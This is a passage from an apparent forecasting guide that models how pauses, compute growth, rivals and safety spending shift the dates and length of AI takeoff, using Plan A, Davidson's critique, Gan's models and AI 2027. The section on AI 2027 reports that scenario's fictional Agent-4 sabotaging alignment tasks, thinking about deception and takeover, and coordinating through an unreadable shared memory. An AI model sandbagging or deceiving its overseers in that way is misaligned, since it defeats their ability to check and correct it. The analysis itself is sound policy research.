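A twelve-month pause usually delays the end of takeoff by less than twelve months. New chips keep arriving while research is paused, researchers may go on collecting ideas they can't use yet, and other developers may not stop. The *net delay* is how much later the end capability arrives after accounting for these effects. The running example has so far held compute constant and followed a single developer, so a complete stop has always delayed the end of takeoff by its full length.

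### Compute that arrives during the pause

Suppose takeoff would need W years if compute stayed at its starting level. Compute grows instead, and research speed grows with it as e^(κt). Here κ (kappa) is the yearly growth rate of research speed, not the safety exponent of the previous section. A developer that stops for the first P years and then works until time t gets through this much research, in years of work at the starting speed:

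(e^(κt) − e^(κP)) / κ

Takeoff ends when that amount reaches W, so

end = (1/κ) × ln(e^(κP) + κW)

Setting P to zero gives the end date without a pause, and the net delay is the difference between the two.

In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, compute grows about fivefold (0.7 orders of magnitude) a year in the early 2030s. If tenfold compute makes takeoff six times faster, as the project estimates, research speed grows by a factor of 6^0.7, or 3.5, each year, and κ is 1.25. A takeoff that would take one year if compute stayed at its starting level then takes 7.8 months without a pause. After a twelve-month pause, the research takes only 2.9 months, so the takeoff ends after 14.9 months and the net delay is 7.1 months.

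| Pause at the start (months) | Net delay (months) | Share of the pause that survives | Time from restart to end (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 48% | 6.2 |
| 6 | 3.1 | 52% | 4.9 |
| 12 | 7.1 | 60% | 2.9 |
| 24 | 17.2 | 71% | 0.9 |

Short pauses lose the largest share of their length. The first day of a pause delays the end of the takeoff by only 1/(1 + κW) of a day, or 44%, because the developer gives up a day of research at the slowest speed and makes it up later at a higher speed. Long pauses lose a smaller share because the time recovered cannot exceed the 7.8 months the unpaused takeoff would have lasted.

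The net delay from a twelve-month pause depends surprisingly little on how much compute matters. It stays between 7.0 and 7.6 months across the project's 80% interval for the effect of tenfold compute, which runs from 3.5 to 8 times. But that interval is for a cut in compute at a frozen level, and applying it to years of growth assumes that adding compute helps as much as removing it hurts.

Here, a pause just before the starting capability arrives cuts the takeoff duration from 7.8 months to 2.9, because the chips that arrive during the pause are ready when takeoff begins. If compute were constant, the pause would not change the duration.

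A rule that stops research but lets compute keep growing still allows this catch-up. The first option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which a government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Companies could use those chips for research again on the day the rule ended.

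### Later pauses recover less

When compute grows, a later stop costs more than an early one. Gan derives the general case in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. If the pause starts at date z, then

e^(κ × end) = e^(κ × end without a pause) + e^(κz) × (e^(κP) − 1)

The last term is the research lost during the pause, and it grows with z because research speeds up during takeoff. In the example above, a twelve-month pause that starts six months into takeoff delays the end by 10.8 months instead of 7.1. Less than two months of research remains at that point, so the developer can make up little of the lost time by working faster after the restart.

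Gan's scenario has an 18-month takeoff and research speed that doubles every year. By his formula, a twelve-month pause delays the end of the takeoff by 5.2 months if it comes at the start and 9.3 months if it comes at month 12. In both cases, the first milestone after the pause still arrives twelve months late. Gan therefore counts the full length of the pause against a country's lead, since a rival could overtake at any milestone, not only at the last one.

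In the scenario, a twelve-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing during it, because the developer catches up afterward and spends less time operating each dangerous model. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the probability. Gan assumes that the danger of building a stronger model depends on how much stronger it is, not on how quickly it follows the last one. If rapid jumps are more dangerous, the early pause could also raise the probability of catastrophe.

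### Ideas that accumulate during the pause

A pause may forbid developers to use new software but still let them look for it. An earlier section modelled that case for a three-month test, in which an AI workforce runs on old software and cannot use its discoveries until the test ends. Over twelve months at constant compute, the same workforce finds a 27-fold improvement in software efficiency. The developer adopts all of it on the day the pause ends, which puts it four months ahead of where a complete stop would have left it.

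The running example can combine the two kinds of accumulation. It needs 10.8 months at constant compute and 7.2 months when research speed grows 3.5-fold each year.

| Twelve-month pause at the start of the running example | Takeoff without the pause (months) | Net delay (months) | Time from restart to end (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant compute, all research stops | 10.8 | 12.0 | 10.8 |
| Constant compute, ideas accumulate | 10.8 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
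| Growing compute, all research stops | 7.2 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| Growing compute, ideas accumulate | 7.2 | 6.2 | 1.5 |

The effects of accumulated ideas and compute growth overlap. Accumulated ideas shorten the net delay by four months when compute is constant but by only 1.2 months when it grows, because with more compute the work they save would have gone quickly anyway.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* ranks the two in the opposite order. In its model, unused gains in software efficiency speed up takeoff more than any other backlog, because they are large and developers can exploit them quickly. The right ranking depends on what the pause permits. In the running example a frozen workforce makes the discoveries, and the backlog would be much larger if the rule let the workforce improve. In the paper's model, shrinking one backlog also tends to enlarge another,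 so a forecaster who adds a ban on algorithm research should check what the idle researchers and chips do instead.

### Davidson's critique of Plan A

Plan A is the most detailed proposal for a long pause during which compute keeps growing. Under it, the United States and China agree to hold back software progress from about 2030 while they continue building data centres. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (July 2026), Davidson argues that the growing stock of chips would make any breakdown of the deal far more dangerous.

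Compute in the scenario grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. He assumes each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so the explosion would go about 5², or 25, times faster if the deal failed in 2033, and 5⁴, or about 600, times faster if it failed in 2040. An explosion that would have lasted a year would last about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

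The second figure is very sensitive to the factor of five because he raises it to the fourth power. The AI Futures Project's median of six gives about 1,300, and its interval gives 150 to 4,100. For 2033, the same interval gives 12 to 64.

The multiplication also assumes that extra compute speeds up everything, and some research steps need serial time. If an experiment takes a week to show its result, the first result arrives after a week however many chips are available. The lagged version of the running example shows how much this matters. Suppose that every improvement takes a week to reach the AI workforce:

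| Research speed | Takeoff without a lag | Takeoff with a one-week lag |
|---|---|---|
| Starting compute | 10.8 months | 12.5 months |
| 25 times faster | 13 days | 6 weeks |
| 600 times faster | half a day | 12 days |

A 600-fold increase in speed shortens the lagged takeoff only about 33-fold. Researchers with so much compute might find ways around a one-week wait, but finding them would take time. So Davidson's single day is best read as a lower limit. Even twelve days would leave governments very little time, so his concern about a breakdown doesn't depend on the one-day figure.

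He describes two further problems. Plan A lets companies research new algorithms as long as they publish them, and an international body decides which ones are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could therefore adopt every banned technique at once. The number of companies and countries with enough compute for a very fast takeoff would also rise through the 2030s.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. If an intelligence explosion was already 99% likely to end in human extinction, making it 100 times faster can't raise that risk much. If a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion and the risk was 10%, the deal could create the danger it was meant to avoid. Davidson is sympathetic to the plan overall.

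The AI Futures Project had anticipated the problem. Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country places its data centres where the other can destroy them if it detects a violation. Davidson doubts that this would work. Detecting a violation or deciding how to respond might take days that the victim doesn't have, and a government would have to accept that it would certainly lose its own data centres to punish a rival that had already pulled ahead.

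In a follow-up post, the AI Futures Project accepted that a version of the plan could limit capabilities mainly through compute instead of algorithms, and said such limits would be easier to enforce. It listed this version as a scenario worth writing but did not adopt it. According to a reply in the comments, the original plan advances capabilities through compute because of concern about secret projects, since algorithms spread to them and compute doesn't.

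Davidson's alternative is to ban the construction of new chips and data centres and let software improve slowly. In the formula above, κ becomes zero, and a complete stop in research again causes a delay equal to its full length. He concedes that software leaks to secret projects more easily, and that progress through compute is probably safer because developers can run large models whose reasoning people can read instead of smaller ones that reason in a form nobody can follow. He still leans towards letting software improve first, because a country that changed its mind could build more chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy chips it had already built.

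The alternative assumes that software can advance without more compute. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, progress follows compute growth, so a compute freeze would eventually stop software progress too. A forecaster who adopts that model should therefore treat a ban on new chips as a pause in its own right.

### The frontier moves with the fastest developer

So far only one developer has been doing research. With several, the end date of the forecast is the date on which the first of them reaches the end capability. A developer that pauses alone delays its own takeoff by its full net delay, but it delays the frontier only until the next developer arrives:

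frontier delay = the smaller of (the developer's own net delay, its lead over the next developer)

The lead has to be measured at the end capability, and it can differ a lot from the lead at the start. Take the running example with growing compute, and a leader that pauses for twelve months at the start, which delays its own finish by 7.4 months:

| Nearest rival | Rival's finish, compared with the leader's unpaused finish | Delay to the frontier |
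|---|---|---|
| Starts takeoff three months later, with as much compute as the leader | 1.5 months later | 1.5 months |
| Three months behind in both software and compute | 3.0 months later | 3.0 months |
| Starts at the same time, with a tenth of the compute | 12.4 months later | 7.4 months |

The rival in the first row halves its disadvantage during takeoff, because it does the same work three months later with faster research. In the last row, the leader can take the whole pause and still finish first, even though both started with identical software. A compute lead therefore leaves more room for a pause than a software lead of a few months.

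The same rule applies to a group of developers that pause together, with their lead measured over the most advanced developer outside the group. If a regulation covers the three leading companies and the fourth is five months behind, the pause can't delay the frontier by more than five months, however long it lasts.

### When the rival learns from the leader

The rule assumes that a rival advances at the same pace whether or not the leader is moving. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives the follower two sources of progress: its own research, and ideas that reach it from the leader. The second source shrinks as the gap closes, and it stops when there is nothing left to copy. The time a follower needs to catch a leader that has halted is then longer than the lead:

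catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

where u is the follower's progress from copying, divided by its progress from its own research, at the moment of the halt. If the follower copies nothing, the ratio is 1 and the lead is all the time the leader has. If u is 3.9, so that copying supplies 80% of the follower's progress, the ratio is 2, and a six-month lead lasts a year.

Gan inferred u from the AI Futures Project's judgement that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up. If the rival had as much compute as the leader, it would close the same six-month lag in 4.4 months instead of twelve.

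When a rival relies on copying the leader, a pause by the leader alone delays takeoff much longer than the simple rule implies. In Gan's model, once the follower overtakes, it has only its own research, which runs at about 13% of the leader's pace. If the leader pauses for 36 months, the follower passes it after a year, but the leader restarts and still completes takeoff first, at month 39.6. That is 21.6 months later than without the pause, compared with at most six months under the simple rule. Forecasters can use the lead as the low estimate of the delay and the leader's own net delay as the high one, and state how much of the rival's progress they assume comes from copying.

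A leader can also slow down without losing its place, as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In Gan's calibration, it could cut capability research from 50% of its compute to 0.86% and never fall behind, which would stretch takeoff from 18 months to about 47. The follower would come very close, however, and a government might regard a lead of a few weeks as no lead at all. At 0.5%, with a quarter of the leader's compute going to safety, the follower would overtake after about 20 months.

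If both countries pause, their relative positions don't change, and the frontier's delay equals the net delay from the compute formula. But the pause becomes harder to maintain over time because chips keep accumulating. A follower that secretly resumed would catch the frozen leader in 12 months at the start of the pause, in 8.6 months after a year and in 5.7 months after two years. If inspectors took ten months to detect a violation, that would be soon enough at the start of the pause but too late a year into it.

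Gan models this as a game in which each country weighs the cost of monitoring against the gain from cooperating. In his example, voluntary cooperation can last until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules it out from the start. He says that no evidence guides some of the values he assigned to the two countries, so these dates are illustrations. The direction of the effect is more useful than the dates, and a forecast that includes a joint pause should raise the chance of a breakdown with every month that compute keeps growing.

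### How competition changes spending on safety

Rivals also affect how much a developer spends on safety during development, and so the size of the alignment tax. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' combined performance. The winner gets a prize unless a developer causes a disaster, in which case every developer bears a cost.

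With the letters changed to avoid a clash, performance and safety are

performance = B × (performance compute)^b

safety = A × (safety compute)^a / performance^k

where safety is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, A and B are constants, and k measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. If a developer scales up both uses of compute by a factor m, safety changes by a factor of m^(a − kb). With a and b at 0.5 and k at 1.5, doubling everything lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by 16%.

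Jensen and colleagues find that in a contest between identical developers, more expensive compute raises safety only if k is greater than a/b. In that case performance grows faster than safety when compute is plentiful, and a higher price cuts performance more than it cuts safety. If k is smaller, cheaper compute makes the contest safer. A pause during which compute grows will end with cheaper compute. If safety gets harder quickly as systems improve, developers would then return to a less safe race, unless they had used the pause to make safety work more productive.

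*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the same research, reports that safety tends to be highest when one developer has an overwhelming advantage and lower when competitors are evenly matched. It can be lowest when the leader is only slightly ahead, because those behind may trade safety for speed to catch up. Making one developer's compute cheap enough can raise safety as high as a regulator wants, but a modest subsidy can lower it. A subsidy can also lower safety if the developer receiving it is only somewhat more cautious than its competitors.

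If a leader pauses alone, it can lose a comfortable lead and end up in that close contest. Suppose the developer in the running example, with constant compute, gives 20% of its research input to safety, and takeoff lasts 12.4 months. It stops for three months, returns to find a rival beside it, and cuts the safety share to 5%. The remaining research takes 11.1 months, so takeoff lasts 14.1 months, a delay of only 1.8 months. A forecaster who kept the tax at 20% would overestimate the delay and miss the three-quarters fall in safety work.

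*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much coordination slows takeoff. Three laboratories race for a commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. They get through takeoff in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on how much compute goes to research. Restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than the common rule. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace.

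Neither model provides a safety share that can be put into the growth law. In Jensen and colleagues' model, each developer chooses its spending once and there is no calendar time, while Gan's figures come from an illustrative calibration. A forecaster can still use the models to make the safety share depend on the lead. For example, the forecast could use the full share while the leader is more than six months ahead and half of it when the gap is smaller. The forecaster can then test how much the end date moves when that rule changes.

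## Reading slowdown scenarios as model inputs

Someone writing a slowdown scenario has to decide how rivals respond, what happens to the chips and who ends the pause. A forecaster can read those decisions from the *slowdown branch*, the version of the story in which the actors choose to go slower, and turn them into six inputs: the trigger, the decision maker, what slows down, the exit condition, the lead spent and the date shift.

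To find the date shift, the forecaster subtracts the dates in one branch from those in the other. This gives a net delay, because the story already includes any catch-up. The forecaster also has to look for events in the slowdown branch that speed research up again, since a model that omits them will give the wrong estimate of the delay caused by the slowdown itself.

### Where the endings of AI 2027 part

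*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has a single story up to October 2027 and then two endings, a race and a slowdown. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. By September, OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human, and its 300,000 copies speed up algorithmic progress about 50-fold.

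That month OpenBrain finds signs that Agent-4 is working against it. Adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its results on some alignment tasks, as if it had been sabotaging them. Probes of its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and AI takeover. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, but the evidence is circumstantial and a pause could let China take the lead. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. After a public backlash, the government sets up a committee of officials and company managers to oversee OpenBrain, and the committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

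The evidence existed in September, but the slowdown began only after the leak. A simulation that pauses whenever a test result looks bad would pause a month too early. It would also pause in a world without a whistleblower, where the company might have carried on.

Kokotajlo and colleagues based the racing ending on what seemed most plausible to them and wrote the slowdown ending afterwards, so they probably thought a slowdown was less likely. The 6–4 vote therefore doesn't imply a 60% chance of a slowdown.

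The committee's alternative was a compromise proposed by the chief executive, which gave Agent-4 more safety training and closer monitoring while research continued at almost full speed. If the racing ending includes those measures, the gap between the endings reflects only the additional effect of slowing down.

### What slows down, and until when

The committee lets research continue. It first locks the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 communicate, so they have to write to one another in English. When researchers question isolated copies about their earlier work, the copies contradict one another. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down, returns to older models and trains Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read.

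Agent-4 could speed up AI research 70-fold, while Safer-1 manages 20-fold. Research with Safer-1 therefore runs at 20/70, or 29%, of the speed that Agent-4 would have allowed. A forecaster can use this figure as the leak, the share of progress that continues during a slowdown. Switching to Safer-1 also sets OpenBrain back to somewhere between June, when its speedup was 10-fold, and August, when it was 25-fold. A model that only freezes software progress during a pause would leave out this loss.

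The condition for ending the slowdown is harder to state. In January 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-2, which is transparent and aligned because of a new training method. Each model then helps to oversee the next. By April, staff disagree about whether Safer-4 is aligned, and some beg for more time, but the company continues because DeepCent is close behind. A simulation would end this slowdown when most of the staff accept the safeguards and a rival is near enough to make further delay look dangerous.

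| Milestone | Racing ending | Slowdown ending | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 | None |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | August 2027 | None |
| AI researcher far beyond any human | November 2027 | About February 2028 (Safer-3) | About 3 months |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 (Safer-4) | 4 months |
| Takeoff duration, first row to last | 9 months | 13 months | 4 months |

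(Matching Safer-3 to the third milestone is a judgement, based on its 200-fold speedup of AI research. The dates give only months, so the final gap could be anything from three to five months.)

The US–China treaty in the slowdown ending adds nothing to these figures, because the two sides agree on it in July 2028, after superintelligence has arrived.

### What the four months leave out

During the slowdown, in November 2027, the President uses emergency powers to shut down the AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20% to 50%. If tenfold compute makes research six times faster, as in the estimate used in earlier sections, this 2.5-fold increase roughly doubles research speed. Without the extra compute, the five months from November to April would have taken about ten, and superintelligence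 would have arrived around September 2028, a delay of about nine months instead of four. The nine-month figure is rough because some of the safety work depends on people reading reports, which extra chips don't speed up.

The slowdown also uses up OpenBrain's lead. DeepCent is two months behind in October and catches up by December. OpenBrain pulls ahead again because it has five times as much compute, and by February its cyberattacks are slowing DeepCent by 40%. A forecaster who uses the four-month delay therefore also assumes the shutdown of domestic rivals and the sabotage of a foreign one.

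If only the leading developer slows down, the frontier might be delayed by much less than the length of the slowdown. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American rivals trail OpenBrain by only one month. If neither slowed down, a four-month slowdown at OpenBrain would delay the frontier by about one month.

*AI 2027* warns against reading either ending as advice. It supports the committee's decision to slow down but doesn't endorse many of the choices made in either branch. It describes the slowdown ending as a best guess at how people could "successfully muddle through", helped by luck and by virtuous people winning power struggles, and calls the ending's assumptions about alignment optimistic. A note adds that this ending was harder to write because the aim was to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point.

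The scenario required the slowdown to succeed, so its four-month length is conditional on success. If alignment had been harder, the same committee might have needed much longer or might have resumed without a solution. A forecaster should treat four months as one optimistic case, not as the centre of a distribution.

The length of the delay is more useful than the scenario's calendar dates, because a forecaster can apply it to a different start date. AI 2027 includes a note, added in November 2025, explaining that 2027 was its authors' most likely year for human-level AI at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

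### Moving the delay into another forecast

Superintelligence comes two months after the branch point in the racing ending and six months after it in the slowdown ending. Another model can represent this delay as four added months or as a tripling of the time from the branch point to superintelligence.

In the running example, a branch point seven-ninths of the way through takeoff falls at 8.4 months, with 2.4 months left. Adding four months makes the takeoff 14.8 months long, while tripling the remaining time makes it 15.6. The two methods give similar results because takeoff in the running example is about as fast as in the scenario.

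Representing the slowdown as a fixed difference or as a ratio gives different results when the baseline is much slower. AI 2027 considers it plausible that progress in 2027 could be up to five times slower or faster than it describes. At a fifth of the speed, the nine-month takeoff lasts 45 months, of which ten remain at the branch point. The difference still adds four months, but the ratio adds twenty. The ratio is the better choice if AI does most of the safety work, as in the scenario, because that work speeds up and slows down with the technology. The difference suits delays set by people, such as the time the committee needs to read a safety case.

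### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* (AI Futures Project, July 2026) is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments make a deal and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The AI Futures Project presents it as what should happen, not what will. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the earlier scenario, calls it "a wish list" in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). A forecaster can use it as a conditional forecast of what would follow from such a deal, but it gives no reason to think the deal is likely.

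According to *AI 2040 forecast explained*, a column by the consultancy TIMEWELL, when the group began writing, co-author Thomas Larsen put roughly even odds on progress being at least as fast as in the 2030 baseline. The year 2027 played the same role for Kokotajlo in the earlier scenario. The move from 2027 to 2030 therefore reflects a change of author as well as a change of view, so date shifts should be measured between two branches of one scenario, never between two scenarios.

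Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that under the plan, development would take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. In a model, this shifts the date by ten years and lengthens the takeoff from about one year to about ten.

The deal's trigger is political, and one reader commenting on the group's announcement objected that the plan assumes politicians will, by 2028, see AI as inseparable from competition with China. The reader also thought a government that alarmed might take over the AI companies, an option missing from the scenario. A model should therefore draw the deal's start date from a wide range and include runs in which the deal never starts.

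The deal restricts algorithms while compute grows about 10,000-fold by 2040, so most of the permitted progress comes from added compute. In their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox describe the deal as a ban on runaway intelligence explosions. The decade is spent solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible, which together are the exit condition.

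The plan slows capability takeoff far more than it slows the economy. Rodriguez and Cox report that the economy still roughly doubles every year and that only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s. A footnote in the scenario puts world economic growth during the 2030s at about 200-fold, or a doubling every sixteen months. A forecaster who measured takeoff by economic growth would hardly notice the slowdown.

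### How strict the software limits have to be

Plan A estimates that a tenfold change in research compute changes the speed of an intelligence explosion sixfold. From this, we can work out what the deal has to suppress. Suppose that superintelligence needs one year of research at the speed possible with 2030's compute, and that the deal spreads this research evenly over ten years. Research can then run at only a tenth of that speed.

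| Year | Compute, relative to 2030 | Unrestricted research speed, relative to 2030 | Share of that speed the deal can allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 2033 | 100 | 36 | 0.3% |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 1,300 | 0.008% |

(The table assumes that the growth in compute starts in 2030. Larger models also raise capability directly, which would leave even less room for software research.)

Entering Plan A as a constant tenfold slowdown would wrongly remove most of its ten years. If the leak stays at 10% while compute grows on the plan's schedule, the year of research would take only about 25 months, and superintelligence would arrive in early 2032. Keeping the ten years requires the leak to shrink as the chips accumulate.

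The same arithmetic applies to cheating. By 2033, a hidden project with 1% of the world's AI chips would have as much compute as the whole world had in 2030. In a discussion of treaty verification, *AI 2027* suggests that a secret cluster with 5% of the previous compute could do research roughly 5% as fast. Plan A's estimate implies about 10%, because research speed falls less than compute does. A forecast can use either figure for the speed of secret research under a treaty that shuts down every declared data centre. Davidson's critique, covered in the previous section, concerns the collapse of the whole deal.

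Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement disagreed about whether compute controls could work. One argued that researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict research sharing. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If the first commenter is right, a model of Plan A needs to include a yearly probability that such a breakthrough ends the slowdown, whatever the governments do.

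### Plans S, B, C and D

The scenario also includes shorter alternatives, such as Plans S and B. One of its writers said in the same comments that he gave these less detail and let them trail off without a specific outcome. Because they have no end date, a forecaster has to derive the delay from how each plan works.

Plan S shuts down AI development. An unofficial audio discussion, *AI 2040 Plan S*, describes progress slowing at least tenfold, research on algorithms becoming as taboo as human cloning, and a deal that could plausibly collapse within a decade. If compute stays constant, each year of a tenfold slowdown delays a one-year takeoff by 0.9 years. The delay would be 4.5 years if the deal collapsed after five years, and nine years if it lasted a full decade.

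Some supporters want a longer delay. A commenter from Lightcone, which worked on the scenario with the AI Futures Project, favours either a version of Plan S that gains over 25 years or a plan that restricts the supply of compute but lets algorithms improve. He thinks restricting compute could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Delaying a one-year takeoff by 25 years at constant compute requires a leak below 4%, so a tenfold slowdown wouldn't be enough. The scenario's writer agreed that Plan S is a serious proposal and might be better than Plan A.

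For Plans B, C and D, the maximum delay depends on who decides to slow down. If a plan leaves China out, the delay to the frontier can't exceed the American lead, for which Gan used an estimate of four to eight months. If one company acts alone, the limit is its own lead, which is three to nine months in *AI 2027* and one month in the later scenario with closer rivals. A rival that depends on copying the leader could take longer to catch up, as the previous section showed.

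| Plan | Delay to superintelligence | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 years | Dates in the scenario |
| A, limiting compute instead of algorithms | 15 to 30 years | A commenter's estimate |
| S | 9 years if it lasts a decade, over 25 in the strictest version | Tenfold slowdown at constant compute; a commenter's goal |
| B, C or D without China | Up to about 4 to 8 months | The American lead |
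| B, C or D with one company acting alone | Up to about 1 to 9 months | That company's lead |

(The last two rows are ceilings that depend on who takes part, not forecasts by the scenario's authors.)

### The two scenarios side by side

| Input | AI 2027, slowdown ending | AI 2040: Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Depicts one possible path | Recommends a policy |
| Trigger | Leaked memo about a misaligned model | Political decision |
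| Decision maker | Committee of officials and company managers | American and Chinese governments |
| What slows down | AI research, to about 29% of its speed at first | Software progress, by more each year |
| What continues | Research with weaker models, on 2.5 times the compute | Growth in compute and in the economy |
| Exit condition | Safeguards most staff accept, and a rival close behind | Alignment solved and power widely spread |
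| Lead spent | Two months, all of it | None while both countries comply |
| Superintelligence without the slowdown | December 2027 | 2030 |
| Superintelligence with it | April 2028 | 2040 |
| Date shift | 4 months | 10 years |
| Takeoff duration | 9 months becomes 13 | About 1 year becomes about 10 |

The date shifts differ thirtyfold, mostly because the two slowdowns start from different political situations. OpenBrain has to finish its slowdown before a rival two months behind overtakes it, while Plan A ends the rivalry before slowing down. Averaging them would give a delay of about five years, which neither scenario supports. A forecaster should treat them as separate branches, each with its own probability.

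### What scenarios and simulations each add

A scenario can reveal events that nobody thought to include in an equation. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, and it reports that working out a complete picture raised questions that had been missed. One example is the forced sale of rivals' compute, which may have more than halved the delay. None of the simulations in earlier sections would produce this sale, because none includes a government that can take chips from one company and give them to another.

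But a scenario follows only one path, so a reader can't change one assumption and see how the end date moves. The simulation by Whitfill and colleagues leaves out governments, whistleblowers and committees, but it lets a forecaster change the growth of compute and see when each milestone arrives. Researchers can also check the simulation against existing models, which they can't do with a scenario's vote in 2027.

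A simulation can also show how sensitive a scenario's end date is to its assumptions. Plan A keeps its deal in force until 2040, though one commenter understood its authors to expect the treaty to fall apart eventually. Suppose the deal has a 5% chance of collapsing each year and superintelligence follows within months of a collapse. The deal survives all ten years to 2040 in 60% of runs, so the median date is still 2040. If the yearly chance is 10%, the deal survives in only 35% of runs, and half of the runs reach superintelligence by late 2036.

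## Putting the additions together and reporting the change in takeoff duration

The total delay from several safety measures isn't the sum of the delays each would add on its own. In the running example, a three-month stop for testing adds 3.0 months, raising the safety share of research from 10% to 20% adds 0.8, and the pause rule with its two thresholds adds 4.0. Together they add 3.8 months instead of 7.8, because safeguards keep improving during the stop and are ready by the time the rule checks them. A forecaster therefore has to simulate all the measures together.

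### The procedure

1. Fix the start and end of takeoff, and record the date of each in every run as well as the gap between them. Ajeya Cotra of METR warns on the blog Planned Obsolescence that people with the shortest forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) tend to have a milder version of it in mind. That exaggerates the time they expect between AGI and superintelligence.
2. Clear the baseline of safety work that it already counts. Note the forecast's conditions, and estimate what share of research input went to safety while its data accumulated.
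3. Place the delays. For each test, decide whether research stops, continues on the previous model or uses the new one straight away.
4. Apply the tax, counting only safety work beyond the share already in the baseline.
5. Add the pause rule, with a test schedule, an exit condition, a leak and a chance that the developer overrides it. Let the safety level rise during takeoff.
6. Add compute growth to the version with safety measures and to the version without them. Then add rivals, and end the run when any developer reaches the end capability.
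7. Draw the uncertain inputs many times, and run each draw both with and without the safety measures. The difference between the two runs then comes only from safety.
8. Report the dates, the durations and the probability of each kind of slowdown.

Steps 3 to 6 change the running example as follows.

| Measure added | Takeoff duration (months) |
|---|---|
| Baseline, constant compute | 10.8 |
| Three-month stop for testing at the start of takeoff | 13.8 |
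| Safety share of research raised from 10% to 20% | 14.6 |
| Pause rule with monthly tests | 14.6 |
| Compute growth that makes research 3.5 times faster each year | 10.9 |
| Unrestricted rival that starts three months later | 8.7, when the rival finishes |

The pause rule adds nothing in this order because developers spend the three-month stop improving their safeguards. If the forecaster adds the rule first, it adds 4.0 months, the stop adds nothing, and the higher safety share reduces the total by 0.2 months. The total is 14.6 months either way. A forecaster who wants to credit each measure separately should show its effect both when it is added first and when it is added last, since any single ordering makes some measures look useless. A simulated total well below the sum of the separate effects indicates that the measures overlap.

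The higher safety share might speed up work on safeguards as well as slow research. If it doubles the number of safety researchers, and that makes safeguards improve 1.5 times as fast, the developer passes both thresholds without the three-month pause. Takeoff then lasts 11.6 months, compared with 14.8 months under the pause rule alone. A model in which the tax slows research but doesn't affect the safety level leaves this out.

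The forecasts with and without safety measures must both include compute growth. When they do, takeoff in the running example lasts 7.2 months without the measures and 10.9 months with them, so the measures add 3.7 months. Comparing 10.9 months with the constant-compute baseline of 10.8 months would make them appear to add about two days.

The fast version also shows a flaw in the test schedule. The test in month 8 stops research for two months. When research resumes, software efficiency climbs from about 5,900 to 1,000,000 in 27 days, and takeoff ends before the next monthly test, so crossing the second threshold never triggers a pause. If developers tested at the threshold itself, research would stop until month 14 and takeoff would last 14.2 months. A forecaster can find such cases by listing the runs in which software passes a threshold and no test follows.

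An unrestricted rival reaches the end capability after 8.7 months, so the frontier gains only 1.5 of the developer's 3.7 months.

### The same measures on published baselines

The one-year baseline matches the *AI 2027* supplement, and the three-year baseline matches Davidson's median for Open Philanthropy. A third baseline comes from the AI Futures Project's November dates. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. If the AI researcher arrives in mid-2027 and the more general system at the end of the year, the gap between them is about six months.

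That figure is the difference between two rough central dates, which need not equal the median gap, and it covers a period that ends before superintelligence. In December 2025, Lifland put the probability of completing the longer transition from full coding automation to superintelligence at 30% within one year and 60% within three, which implies a median of about two years.

| Addition | Six-month baseline | One-year baseline | Three-year baseline |
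|---|---|---|---|
| Two short pauses, 25 days in total | 0.8 months (14%) | 0.8 months (7%) | 0.8 months (2%) |
| One three-month stop in research | 3.0 months (50%) | 3.0 months (25%) | 3.0 months (8%) |
| 20% tax on research compute | 1.1 months (19%) | 2.3 months (19%) | 6.8 months (19%) |
| 50% tax on research compute | 4.3 months (71%) | 8.6 months (71%) | 25.7 months (71%) |
| Both short pauses, the stop and the 20% tax | 5.0 months (83%) | 6.1 months (51%) | 10.6 months (30%) |
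| Ten-year agreement that starts during takeoff | 120 months | 120 months | 120 months |

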